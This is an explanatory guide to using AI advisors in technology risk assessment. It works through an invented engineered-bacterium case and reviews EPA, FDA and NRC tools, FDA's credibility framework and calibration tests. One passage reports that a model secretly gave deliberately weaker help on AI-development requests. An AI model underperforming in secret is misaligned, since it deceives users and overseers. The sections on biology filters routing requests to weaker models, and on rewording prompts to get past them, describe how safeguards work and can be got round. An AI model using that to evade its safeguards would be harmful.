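# Using AI systems to assess risky technologies: how their advice can mislead and how to check it

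## What a technology risk assessment is and where AI now helps to make one

A technology risk assessment is a structured estimate of what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is and how uncertain the estimate is. Regulators make or order one before they approve a new chemical, drug or reactor, and companies make them for their own products, including AI systems. People used to do all the reading and writing, with statistical models for some of the calculations. AI systems now do some of the reading and writing. An *AI advisor* is an AI system whose output informs someone else's decision. The *commissioner* is the person or body that orders the assessment and will use it.

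A hypothetical ministry has to decide whether to allow a field trial of an engineered soil bacterium. The bacterium supplies nitrogen to wheat, so farmers would need less fertiliser. The ministry has many studies of related strains, no study of this strain outdoors, and an AI advisor that can produce an assessment by the end of the week. All numbers in this case are invented.

### The parts of an assessment

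The *hazard* is the harm the thing could do. The bacterium might crowd out native soil microbes or pass its engineered genes to them. *Exposure* is who or what comes into contact with it, how much of it and for how long. Here that includes the trial plots, the neighbouring fields and the stream at the bottom of the hill. Risk depends on both, so a dangerous organism in a sealed tank may pose far less risk than a mildly harmful one spread across a province. For chemicals, toxicologists also want the dose-response relation, which is how the harm grows with the dose. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence Tools and Open Data Practices for EPA Chemical Hazard Assessments* lists both hazard identification and dose-response among the things that human health assessments at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cover.

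To estimate risk from hazard and exposure, an assessor judges the *likelihood* and *severity* of harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) quotes one standard definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper reviews methods that AI developers could borrow from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Suppose the assessment puts the chance that the bacterium spreads beyond the plots at 1 in 50 (all figures in this example are invented). In 99 of 100 such cases the spread costs €500,000 in monitoring and clean-up. In the remaining case it damages soils across a farming region and costs €2 billion. The expected loss is then

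0.02 × 0.99 × €500,000 + 0.02 × 0.01 × €2 billion ≈ €10,000 + €400,000 = €410,000.

Nearly 98 percent of that sum comes from an outcome with a probability of 1 in 5,000. Risks like this, where most outcomes are mild but rare ones cause very large losses, are called *long-tailed*. The last part of the assessment, *uncertainty*, matters a great deal for them. If the 1-in-100 figure could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the expected loss could be anything from about €50,000 to about €4 million, so a report that gives only the €410,000 leaves out most of what the ministry needs to know.

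This assessment does not settle whether the ministry should allow the trial. If the expected benefit is €3 million (also invented), one minister might compare the two sums and approve. Another might refuse, believing that no fertiliser saving justifies a known chance of ruining a region's soils. Both have read the assessment correctly, but they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and more data on the bacterium would not resolve that. Under ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard that Koessler and Schuett follow, an assessment identifies risks, analyses them, and then evaluates whether they are acceptable. The assessment can therefore compare a risk with a criterion for acceptability, but the criterion has to come from outside the assessment. Often a law supplies it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), for example, EPA has to decide whether a new chemical presents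 an "unreasonable risk". When an AI advisor's report concludes that a risk is "acceptable", it contains a value judgement alongside its estimates, and the commissioner needs to know whose judgement that is.

### Forms of AI advisor

The simplest form of AI help is a tool that finds and summarises studies. Decision-makers, or more often their staff, get a reading list or digest and weigh the evidence themselves. The tool's errors are mostly omissions, such as a relevant study ranked so low that nobody reads it.

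A language model, a system trained to produce text, can go further and write the whole report. The commissioner gives it a question, and perhaps a set of documents, and gets back an assessment with a conclusion. This is convenient, but it is hard to separate which evidence was chosen, how it was weighed and how it was worded, because the report presents them together.

A panel of simulated experts imitates the Delphi technique, an older procedure for collating expert judgements, mostly forecasts. The commissioner prompts language models to play, for example, a microbiologist, a soil ecologist and an agronomist. Each gives a probability with reasons, reads the others' reasons and revises. The result is a probability with a spread around it. If the simulated experts all run on one model, they may share its gaps in knowledge. A narrow spread is then little evidence that the estimate is right,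 even though it looks like agreement among independent people.

Predictive models of toxicity have a narrower role, which is to supply a single value for someone else's calculation. They learn from tested substances how chemical structure relates to effects in the body, then estimate the effect of an untested one. *Artificial intelligence for toxicokinetic parameterization in environmental exposure assessment* (Chen, 2026) reviews models that predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a chemical. These predictions can be used in mechanistic models that convert outside exposure into a dose inside the body, so an error in the prediction carries through to the later steps. Many of the reviewed models were trained on data about pharmaceuticals or mixed collections of chemicals. An industrial pollutant may fall outside their *applicability domain*, the range of cases similar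 enough to the training data to support a prediction.

The last form is a simulation of a policy's effects. The modeller builds an artificial population (farmers, inspectors, soil microbes), runs it under different rules and compares the results. For the bacterium, the ministry might ask what happens with and without a 100-metre buffer strip. The results can include scenarios that no field study has measured, which makes simulations attractive but also hard to check.

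Real systems mix these forms. For example, a system that writes reports may call a toxicity model and quote its output in a sentence that looks like any other.

### What agencies use now and what they plan

The systems that EPA is documented as using for chemical assessment mostly find and sort studies. EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane* (2026), the plan for gathering evidence on a chlorinated industrial chemical, gives the clearest description of one. Database searches in 2019 and 2025 returned 8,231 references, which software called SWIFT-Review filtered by topic. It used keyword strings for some topics and, for others, example papers that staff had marked as relevant or irrelevant. Staff then used a second program, SWIFT-Active Screener, to screen titles and abstracts for the chemical's physical properties and its behaviour in the environment. As a reviewer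 accepts or rejects each paper, a statistical model recalculates which unread papers are most likely to be relevant, and a separate model estimates how many relevant papers remain.

EPA staff also checked references that the keyword strings had passed over and found that fewer than 5 percent were false negatives, meaning papers that met the criteria. This check is useful, but it tests only the keyword strings, not the learning model. It also doesn't measure the share of relevant studies that the strings missed. To use made-up numbers, if 4 percent of 5,000 discarded references met the criteria, the strings would have missed 200 relevant studies, which could be more than they kept.

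The EPA also uses AI. *AI tools used in EPA's Systematic Review Process* (Watford, 2025) describes AI-based software that screens literature and extracts data for chemical assessments. *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) lists a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for predicting how pollution reaches people, and a secure chatbot for staff.

Generative AI, which writes text, had reached the pilot stage. EPA's *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in Chemical Risk Assessment* describes a project from November 2024 in which a language model drafts a judgement on whether a study is good enough to use, with a written justification. This is a bigger step than sorting papers because study evaluation determines which evidence counts. In August 2025, Watford said the agency was still investigating generative AI for study evaluation.

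The EPA is planning two more tools, which Borst (2025), in *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews*, found in the agency's internal inventory of AI projects. The "AI Chemist Assistant" would search data repositories for information on a chemical and its close relatives, "possibly saving hundreds of staff hours" on each review. "EcoVault" would summarise scientific studies and let staff ask questions about them. Borst reported that the models had not yet been developed.

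Project counts can mislead on this point. EPA's internal inventory grew from 17 entries in late 2024 to 103 in August 2025, but its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* defines a use case as any scenario in which AI is "designed, developed, procured or used", so the total includes ideas as well as working systems. *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026) reviews the published 2025 list. In it, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig judged adoption "much more aspirational than real". They found one deployed tool that EPA classes as high-impact, which picks hazardous-waste producers for inspection. Another deployed tool, which ranks literature for revisions of the national air quality standards, is closer to risk assessment. A tool to extract data from pesticide registration documents was not yet in use. The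 article mentions neither the AI Chemist Assistant nor EcoVault, though EPA does not publish every entry.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved faster, at least in the number of people using its tools. It launched Elsa, a chatbot for its own staff, in June 2025. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reports that by December more than 70 percent of staff used Elsa, and that the agency had added AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, for work that includes reviewing products before they reach the market. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the 2026 version generates documents, analyses data and works on top of HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data sources and systems. Elsa is therefore partly a search tool and partly a report writer. The FDA says its experts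 verify inputs, analysis and outputs. Its officials also say AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but they do not rule it out for later. Hogan Lovells found it unclear how often Elsa invents citations.

*NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had delivered one internal tool, SimplifAI. For 2026 the commission planned pilots of AI agents and a tool for acceptance reviews, the first check that an application is complete enough to examine. In June 2026 Sall, the commission's chief data officer, said that AI was already shortening licensing reviews. The headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, puts the saving at months. This is an official's account of time saved and gives no evidence on whether the reviews are as good as before.

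All three agencies are American, and their practice is no guide to how far European or Asian regulators have gone.

### The case for delegating

EPA has a backlog of new chemicals awaiting risk assessment. According to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency used to issue risk determinations for only about 20 percent of new chemical submissions and let the rest go to market without one. A 2016 amendment requires a determination for every notice, which increased the workload about fivefold. EPA receives roughly 500 notices and applications a year, and most full notices have a 90-day review limit. On 1 April 2025, 564 cases were open. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counts 416 of 453 pending new chemicals as past the deadline and 307 as stalled for over a year.

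The council has an interest in faster approvals, but delay also leaves old risks in place. Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements* summarises a report that 799 pesticide cases are due for review by the end of fiscal 2026 and that the backlog keeps the agency from reassessing older pesticides. Inside EPA's *EPA Weighs Expanded AI Uses In Response To White House Directive* (2025) reports that the staff who would do this work is shrinking. Laboratory tests are unlikely to clear the backlog, since Chen notes that they are costly and handle few chemicals at a time. For many substances, the realistic alternative to an AI-assisted assessment is therefore a very late assessment or none at all.

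Not every gain in speed comes from AI, though. The EPA raised its output of risk assessments for low-volume chemicals from 15 a month to 53, which it attributed to "several process improvements" (EPA, 2025). A commissioner with a backlog should ask what better management would achieve before considering an AI advisor.

Human assessments are not so good either. Assessors with the same file can choose different default assumptions and reach different answers. Fitch, in *A Prototype AI-Powered Screening Level Dermal Occupational Exposure Assessment Tool*, gives this inconsistency as the reason to build a language-model tool for estimating how much of a chemical reaches workers' skin. The complaint is fair, but the chemical industry's research programme is behind the project, and the error the abstract describes is that overly conservative assumptions can inflate exposure estimates. A tool built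 to correct overestimates also needs to be checked for underestimates.

People also cheat and work under pressure. EPA's trichloroethane protocol excludes two studies by Industrial Biotest Labs, which had given the agency falsified information. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) describes an internal training video about evaluations of existing chemicals, in which a senior science adviser tells staff to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative" and, "when it passes, stop". More than two dozen reviews in that programme have all missed their legal deadlines.

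It is therefore fair to compare an AI advisor's assessment with the one people would actually have produced, given their time and instructions. This comparison helps the case for delegation, but less than one might hope. An AI advisor that reads the same literature will draw on the same falsified studies. It can also be told to stop when the chemical passes, and it would apply that instruction to every file, with no staff member involved who could leak the video.

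### Why the result is hard to check

Most delegated work gets some kind of test. Users can see whether software runs, and a second translator can check the first one's translation. The natural test of a risk assessment is whether the harm occurs, but for rare harms that test can almost never distinguish a good assessment from a bad one.

In the bacterium example, which uses invented numbers, the AI advisor puts the chance of the severe outcome at 1 in 5,000. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the advisor has understated the danger tenfold. The ministry allows the trial and nothing happens. The chance of that was 99.98 percent if the advisor was right and 99.8 percent if the true figure was 1 in 500. The ratio of these chances is 1.0018, so the quiet trial is practically no evidence for the advisor's figure. It would take about 1,280 independent trials without a disaster to favour 1 in 5,000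 over 1 in 500 by ten to one. By comparison, EPA's statistics show 13 applications for environmental release, the American route for field tests of new microbes, between the middle of 2016 and April 2025.

The ministry also decides only once. If it refuses the trial, it never learns what the bacterium would have done. If it allows the trial with a buffer strip and no harm follows, it can't tell whether the strip worked or was never needed. Harm to soil can also take decades to show, and by then the strain may have spread widely and the officials who read the report may have retired.

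When outcomes cannot show whether an advisor gives good advice, people must judge it by its record on questions with known answers, its sources and reasoning, and its owners' documents on how they tested it. Outsiders may not be able to see those documents. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group for public employees, EPA withheld its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools on the grounds that they were part of its internal deliberations. The group has appealed.

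An AI assessment can mislead the people who commissioned it in three main ways. Its probabilities can be poorly *calibrated*, meaning that events it puts at 1 in 5,000 happen much more or much less often than that. It can lean toward what those people want or already believe, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. Or it can rely on a simulation whose results nobody can compare with real events.

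## Deciding what to delegate and writing the question

The ministry's first draft of its question is "Is the field trial safe?" "Safe" could mean that no bacterium leaves the plots, that any that leave soon die, or that any damage costs less than the fertiliser saved. An AI advisor has to pick one meaning to answer the question, and its report may not state which. Officials therefore need to decide what they mean by "safe" before they ask.

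### From the decision to the sub-questions

They begin by writing the decision as a choice among the ministry's options. The ministry can refuse the trial, allow it as the applicant proposes, allow it with a buffer strip and regular soil sampling, or postpone it until someone has run a greenhouse experiment. Postponement is easy to forget, and if the question lists only approval and refusal, the AI system is unlikely to mention that a cheap experiment would settle much of the dispute.

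Next, the officials list what they would need to know in order to choose, and strike out every item whose answer could not change the choice. The chance that the bacterium persists in the neighbours' soil stays on the list, since a high figure would favour refusal and a middling one the buffer strip. They then sort what remains into facts that someone can look up, quantities that a measurement can test, quantities that no measurement can test in time, and value judgements. A shortened list for the bacterium might look like this:

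| Sub-question | Kind | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which genes did the applicant insert? | Fact to look up | Advisor, citing a source |
| How long did related strains survive in published field studies? | Fact to look up | Advisor, citing a source |
| What share of cells survives two months in soil from the site? | Testable quantity | Advisor, if its estimates pass a test; otherwise an experiment |
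| How far does heavy rain carry living cells? | Testable quantity | Advisor, if its estimates pass a test; otherwise an experiment |
| What is the yearly chance that the strain persists outside the plot? | Untestable in practice | Experts, with the advisor as one opinion among several |
| What is the chance of damage to soils across the region? | Untestable in practice | Experts, with the advisor as one opinion among several |
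| How much risk to the neighbours' soil is a cheaper fertiliser worth? | Value judgement | The minister, within the law |

### What to hand over and what to keep

Looking up facts is the easiest part to delegate, because the answers are quick to check. If the advisor cites a page of the application, an official can open that page. Omissions are harder to catch, so it helps if a specialist names a few important studies beforehand and then looks for them in the report.

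Some values that look like facts are predictions. A company that notifies EPA of a new industrial chemical has to submit only the test data it already has, so, according to EPA's *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA*, the agency may need to predict more than 150 attributes of one substance. It predicts them from the chemical's structure, from closely related chemicals or by professional judgement, among other methods. The ministry should therefore require the advisor to mark each value as measured or predicted and to name the organism it comes from.

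A testable quantity has a *ground truth*, an actual value against which someone can score the estimate. Before relying on the advisor's figure for survival in local soil, the ministry can ask it about strains whose survival laboratories have measured but not yet published. If those estimates are close to the measured values, the ministry has some reason to trust the next one. Where measuring is quick and cheap, though, a measurement is still better than an estimate from an advisor that has tested well.

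The AI report will put the yearly chance of persistence at 0.2 percent per trial (an invented figure, like all the numbers in this case). Like the chance of severe damage, this is too small to confirm with one trial in which nothing goes wrong. The advisor's estimate may still be useful, as long as it isn't the only basis for the decision and the human experts write down their own figures before they see it.

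Splitting an untestable quantity can make parts of it testable. For the strain to persist outside the plot, living cells have to leave and then establish themselves. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that cells leave and, if they do, a 10 percent chance that they establish themselves. Multiplying these gives the report's 0.2 percent (all three figures are invented). Soil samples from around earlier trials of related strains can help check the 2 percent, and tests in pots of soil from the neighbouring fields can help check the 10 percent. Officials who dislike the result can see which factor they dispute. The multiplication works only if the 10 percent applies to the conditions in which cells leave. Heavy rain washes more cells downhill and also keeps the soil moist enough for them to live, so a figure from a dry greenhouse could be too low.

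People should make the value judgements. Data can't settle how much risk to the neighbours' soil is acceptable, and the neighbours haven't authorised a language model to decide it. The model can help with the facts, for example by listing the thresholds that other regulators have used, but the law determines who may set this one. Officials also have to look for value judgements in questions that seem factual. For example, the answer to "Will the trial cause significant harm to soil life?" depends on what counts as significant. Officials can instead ask how far the number of native species in a soil sample would fall, and for how long, and then decide for themselves whether that is too much.

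Splitting the question into a list limits it to what the list's writers thought of. A good ecologist who was asked an open question might point out that the bacterium could feed weeds as well as wheat. The ministry can still invite such points by ending the list with an open question ("What else could go wrong?") and treating the answers as leads for someone to investigate. A bad lead does little harm, so it is reasonable to ask this of an advisor whose accuracy nobody has tested.

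### How the definition changes the answer

The ministry finally sends the question about persistence in this form:

> If one trial of the proposed size is run without a buffer strip, what is the chance that the engineered strain persists outside the plot in any one year? "Persists" means that two soil samples from more than 10 metres beyond the edge, taken at least six months apart, both contain living cells with the strain's genetic marker.

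The advisor's answer is 0.2 percent. Small changes to the wording would have produced very different answers. All the numbers in the question and the table are invented.

| What counts | Trials | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strain persists, as defined above | 1 | 1 year | 0.2% |
| The strain persists, or its engineered genes turn up in native bacteria | 1 | 1 year | 0.7% |
| Any living cell gets outside the plot, even briefly | 1 | 1 year | 2% |
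| The strain persists | 1 | 10 years | 2% |
| The strain persists at one site or more | 50 | 1 year | 9.5% |
| The strain persists at one site or more | 50 | 10 years | 63% |

The 2 percent for any escape is the 1-in-50 chance of spread from the ministry's first calculation. The row with the engineered genes adds an assumed 0.5 percent chance that they move into native bacteria, which matters if the genes worry the ministry more than the strain does. For longer periods and more trials, the formula is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, where n is the number of trials multiplied by the number of years. It assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the trials are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful, since a strain that fails to settle in the first year may have little chance later, and one wet spring would affect all 50 sites together. Even so, the same report could justify both "0.2 percent" for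 an applicant with one trial in mind and "more likely than not" for an official thinking of a national programme.

The definition also has to fit what a laboratory can detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a roundtable with more than 50 experts, recalls that naturally occurring microbes often set off the alarms of BioWatch, the American programme that monitors cities for biological attacks. Soil is full of relatives of the ministry's bacterium, so its test could also give false alarms. Suppose the ministry took 400 samples and the test wrongly reported the strain in 0.5 percent of them (these figures are also invented). If a single positive sample counted as failure, the trial would have about an 87 percent chance of failing even if none of the samples contained the strain. The question therefore requires two positive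 samples and a genetic marker.

An advisor can also misread a well-defined question, as happened with a question about ransoms in a study of simulated experts. An easy precaution is to have the advisor restate the event, the period and the conditions next to every number it gives. An official can then compare the restatement with the original question before anyone uses the number.

### What the advisor has to work with

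How many sub-questions fall into each group depends on the field. In biotechnology, there is extensive literature on familiar organisms. Farmers have put nitrogen-fixing bacteria on bean and clover seeds for more than a century, so an advisor can find real measurements of how such bacteria survive and move. On the ministry's strain, which has new genes and a new host plant, it will find only what the applicant supplied. The danger is that the report moves from the measured bacteria to the new strain in the middle of a paragraph. Results from one place are also a poor guide to another. Participants in the Federation's roundtable, discussing how far AI could help someone misuse biology, pointed to uneven data, variation between settings and the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. The first two problems apply just as much to a strain that did well in one region's clay soil and will now be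 used in another region's sandy soil.

Nanotechnology deals with materials whose structures measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Data on their hazards are sparser, and laboratories do not always measure the same thing. Effects can depend on a particle's size, shape and coating and on whether the particles clump together, and studies do not always record all of these. The dose is also ambiguous, because one gram of spheres 10 nanometres across contains 1,000 times as many particles as one gram of 100-nanometre spheres of the same material, and has ten times the total surface area. If surface area or particle number causes the harm, two studies that gave animals the same mass may have tested very different doses. It is much more useful for a commissioner to ask an advisor to extract what each laboratory measured and list what is missing than to ask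 for an average over all the studies.

There are almost no data on molecular manufacturing, which would use hypothetical machines to build products by placing molecules one at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, so there are no exposures or accidents to study. An advisor can set out the arguments and check whether a proposed design breaks a known law of physics. Any probability of disaster it gives comes from other people's speculation, so a commissioner would do better to ask for the arguments alone.

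There are many documents about AI policy but few experiments that test it. When a country starts requiring licences for training large models, the technology, the economy and the behaviour of other countries are changing too, and nobody can rerun the same years without the licences to compare. People also disagree about the aim. Slower AI development is a drawback to someone who wants faster growth but may be the goal for someone who fears an accident, so choosing what to measure already involves a value judgement. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant in the roundtable noted that the research shaping policy on AI and biology in 2025 came out in 2024 and used models from 2022. An AI advisor can compare the texts of laws, count reported incidents and make short-term forecasts that someone later scores, but it can't assess whether licensing "works" until someone has decided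 what that means.

### How much testing the answer needs

The ministry now has its question and has to decide how much proof of accuracy to demand before it uses the answer. A good scheme to borrow is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It has seven steps:

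1. Define the *question of interest*, the specific question or decision that the model addresses.
2. Define the *context of use*: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will use with it.
3. Assess the *model risk*.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
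7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk here means the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that does harm. It depends on the model's *influence* (the weight of its output relative to the other evidence) and the *consequence* of a wrong decision. FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

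The FDA wants companies to judge the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to the model's role. The consequence of wrongly allowing the trial therefore stays high however the ministry uses the advisor, and the ministry can reduce the model risk only by reducing the advisor's influence. As the vial example shows, that takes a separate measurement of the same thing. A greenhouse experiment, together with estimates from ecologists who have not seen the AI report, would lower the advisor's influence. Adding a second official who reads only that report would not, and neither would labeling the report "supporting information" if its 0.2 percent is the ministry's only estimate of persistence.

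The fourth step takes the most work. The plan should describe the model, the data its developers used and the tests it will undergo, with more detail and stricter pass marks where the model risk is higher. FDA wants the test data to be independent of the data used in development. If people will work with the model, the test should measure how well they perform together. The data requirements are hard to meet with a commercial language model. FDA asks companies to specify the data behind any pre-trained model they use, but a ministry that rents one usually can't do this. The model's training data may also already include any published study the ministry would like to use as a test, so it is best to test the model on unpublished results.

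If the evidence of credibility falls short at the seventh step, FDA lists five options. The company can add other kinds of evidence to lower the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls in place against the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. The evidence for an estimate of the chance of region-wide soil damage will always fall short, because there are no cases to test against. More rigorous testing can't help, so the ministry can only add other evidence, take precautions such as the buffer strip, or not use the number.

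FDA wrote the draft for narrower circumstances than the ministry's. FDA took the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The draft addresses companies, so it does not cover how FDA's own staff use their chatbot Elsa. It also leaves out AI that only makes work more efficient, for example by drafting a submission, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A ministry should be careful with that exception, because an AI that drafts a risk assessment also drafts its conclusion. FDA sets no numerical pass marks. Rating influence and consequence takes expert judgement, and an applicant in a hurry will tend to rate both low.

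The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, when Drug Discovery News listed it as "still pending finalization". Its future is uncertain because several of the people behind FDA's AI strategy have left, including the commissioner and the chief AI officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, as saying it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are". The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that FDA's drug centre has added a document on software assurance for AI-based systems to its planned guidance. Anyone looking for a final version should also search for "super intelligence", which FDA (2026) now calls AI under a presidential order.

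European regulators have agreed to the general approach. On 14 January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released ten joint principles. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* describes them as a signal of later guidance, not as formal guidance. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) is only a few pages long and contains no procedure, but its principles include a well-defined context of use and validation in proportion to the model risk. Another principle is that developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with it.

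### When a different model answers

For biological questions, it is not always obvious what the complete system is. Knowledge used to assess an engineered microbe can also help someone build a dangerous one, so AI developers put filters on their strongest models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set the filter so broadly that this happened to most requests about biology and chemistry. Fewer than 5 percent of all sessions were affected, but the share would probably be much higher for a ministry assessing an engineered bacterium.

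Anthropic has since narrowed the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor released in November also passes flagged biology questions to Opus 5. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can also create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

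A harmless question can trigger the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filter checks everything the model reads, including attached files and search results. A toxicology annex in the applicant's dossier might therefore trigger it, even if the official asks only about rainfall. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users of the ordinary app see a notice and a label on the answer. Software that calls the model directly gets a substitute model only if its operator has set one up. Otherwise, it receives a technically successful response with a code showing that the model stopped. A badly written program could record this as an empty answer and move on to the next question.

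Users have not always known about such limits. At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately less effective help with requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling users. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made this safeguard visible. Before then, it could have weakened a technical assessment of AI development without the commissioner knowing.

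Suppose, using invented figures, that the ministry tests its advisor on general questions about soil, and the strong model gets 90 percent right where the weaker model would get 75 percent. If the filter sends two-thirds of the questions in the real file to the weaker model, the ministry should expect about 80 percent. That average doesn't show where the errors fall. Questions about toxins and gene transfer are the most likely to trigger the filter, and the decision may depend on them. Published scores can mislead in the same way. The column for Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's product page shows 85.1 percent on a protein-design test, but according to a small label, the score belongs to Mythos 5.2, which life scientists have to apply for through a verification programme.

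The ministry should therefore test the advisor through the same interface and with the same kinds of files as in the real job, and record which model wrote each answer. Test results also go out of date. Flagged biology questions went to a different model in August than in June, and FDA's draft recommends retesting after changes that affect performance. If the switch keeps happening, the ministry can apply for vetted access, test the weaker model and use it throughout, or give the affected questions to people. Anthropic also suggests editing a blocked message and trying again, but in a risk assessment the edited question may no longer be the one the ministry needs answered. For example, if an official removes the word "toxin" to get past the filter, the answer may leave out toxins too.

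## Testing whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

The ministry can't check the 0.2 percent estimate, but it can check other probabilities from the same advisor. A soil laboratory supplies unpublished results on 40 related strains, and officials turn each result into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any cells were still alive in clay soil after two months. The advisor gives a probability for each question. All results in the ministry's tests are invented for this example.

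### Scoring yes-or-no questions

Suppose the advisor gave cells a 90 percent chance of survival on 20 of the questions and a 20 percent chance on the other 20. Cells survived in 15 of the 90 percent cases (75 percent) and in 5 of the 20 percent cases (25 percent). Events that a well-calibrated advisor rates at 90 percent happen about 90 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. This advisor was too confident, mostly in its 90 percent answers.

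The *expected calibration error* (ECE) puts the mismatch into one number. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar probabilities, takes the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |p − f|

For each group, n is the number of answers, p is the average stated probability, and f is the share of predicted events that happened. N is the total number of answers. The ministry's result is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.25| = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

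The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The ministry's advisor scores 0.20, and someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. That person's ECE would be zero, though, because exactly half of the 40 events happened. An advisor can therefore have a low ECE without distinguishing between strains, so the ministry needs the Brier score to check whether it does.

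The Brier score is poor at catching errors about rare events. If something happens in 2 percent of cases, an advisor that always gives 2 percent scores 0.0196 on average, and one that always gives 0.2 percent scores 0.0199. Understating the risk tenfold therefore makes the score less than 2 percent worse. The same mistake makes the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, about 29 percent worse, so the logarithmic score is the better choice for questions about unlikely harms.

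### Ranges that are too narrow

For quantities, the ministry asks for a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Here are the answers for five strains (also invented), as the percentage of cells alive after two months:

| Strain | Estimate | 90% range | Measured value | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10–14 | 18 | No |
| B | 30 | 27–33 | 22 | No |
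| C | 8 | 6–10 | 9 | Yes |
| D | 45 | 41–49 | 51 | No |
| E | 20 | 17–23 | 15 | No |

The estimates and the measured values both average 23 percent, so an official who looks only at the averages will conclude that the advisor is excellent. But the *interval coverage*, the fraction of true values that fall inside the advisor's ranges, is 1 in 5 instead of 9 in 10. If the official uses the top of a range to decide how wide to make a buffer strip, the strip will be too narrow.

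Real language models make this mistake too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, each with a 95 percent range. The ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6 percent and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5 percent. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. In a small extra test, web search made two of the more accurate models worse.

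*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that ranges meant to contain the answer 99 percent of the time contained it 65 percent of the time. The paper's explanation is that models behave as though the unlikely ends of the distribution did not exist, which is a weakness when assessing risk. The study used models from 2025, so a commissioner should measure how often the current model's ranges contain the answer before assuming that it is or isn't as overconfident.

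Both groups could largely repair the ranges with *conformal prediction*, a statistical correction that uses questions with known answers. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, the tester divides each error by the width of the stated range. For strain A that is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. With 20 test strains and a target of 90 percent, the tester takes the second-largest ratio and multiplies the width of each new range by it to get the margin on either side of the estimate. If that ratio is 1.5, an estimate of 25 percent with a range of 22 to 28 becomes 25 ± 1.5 × 6, or 16 to 34.

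This correction works if the new case is like a random draw from the same pool as the test cases, which an engineered strain in a new host plant is not. It also applies only to ranges for quantities, which it widens, and can't correct a single probability such as 0.2 percent.

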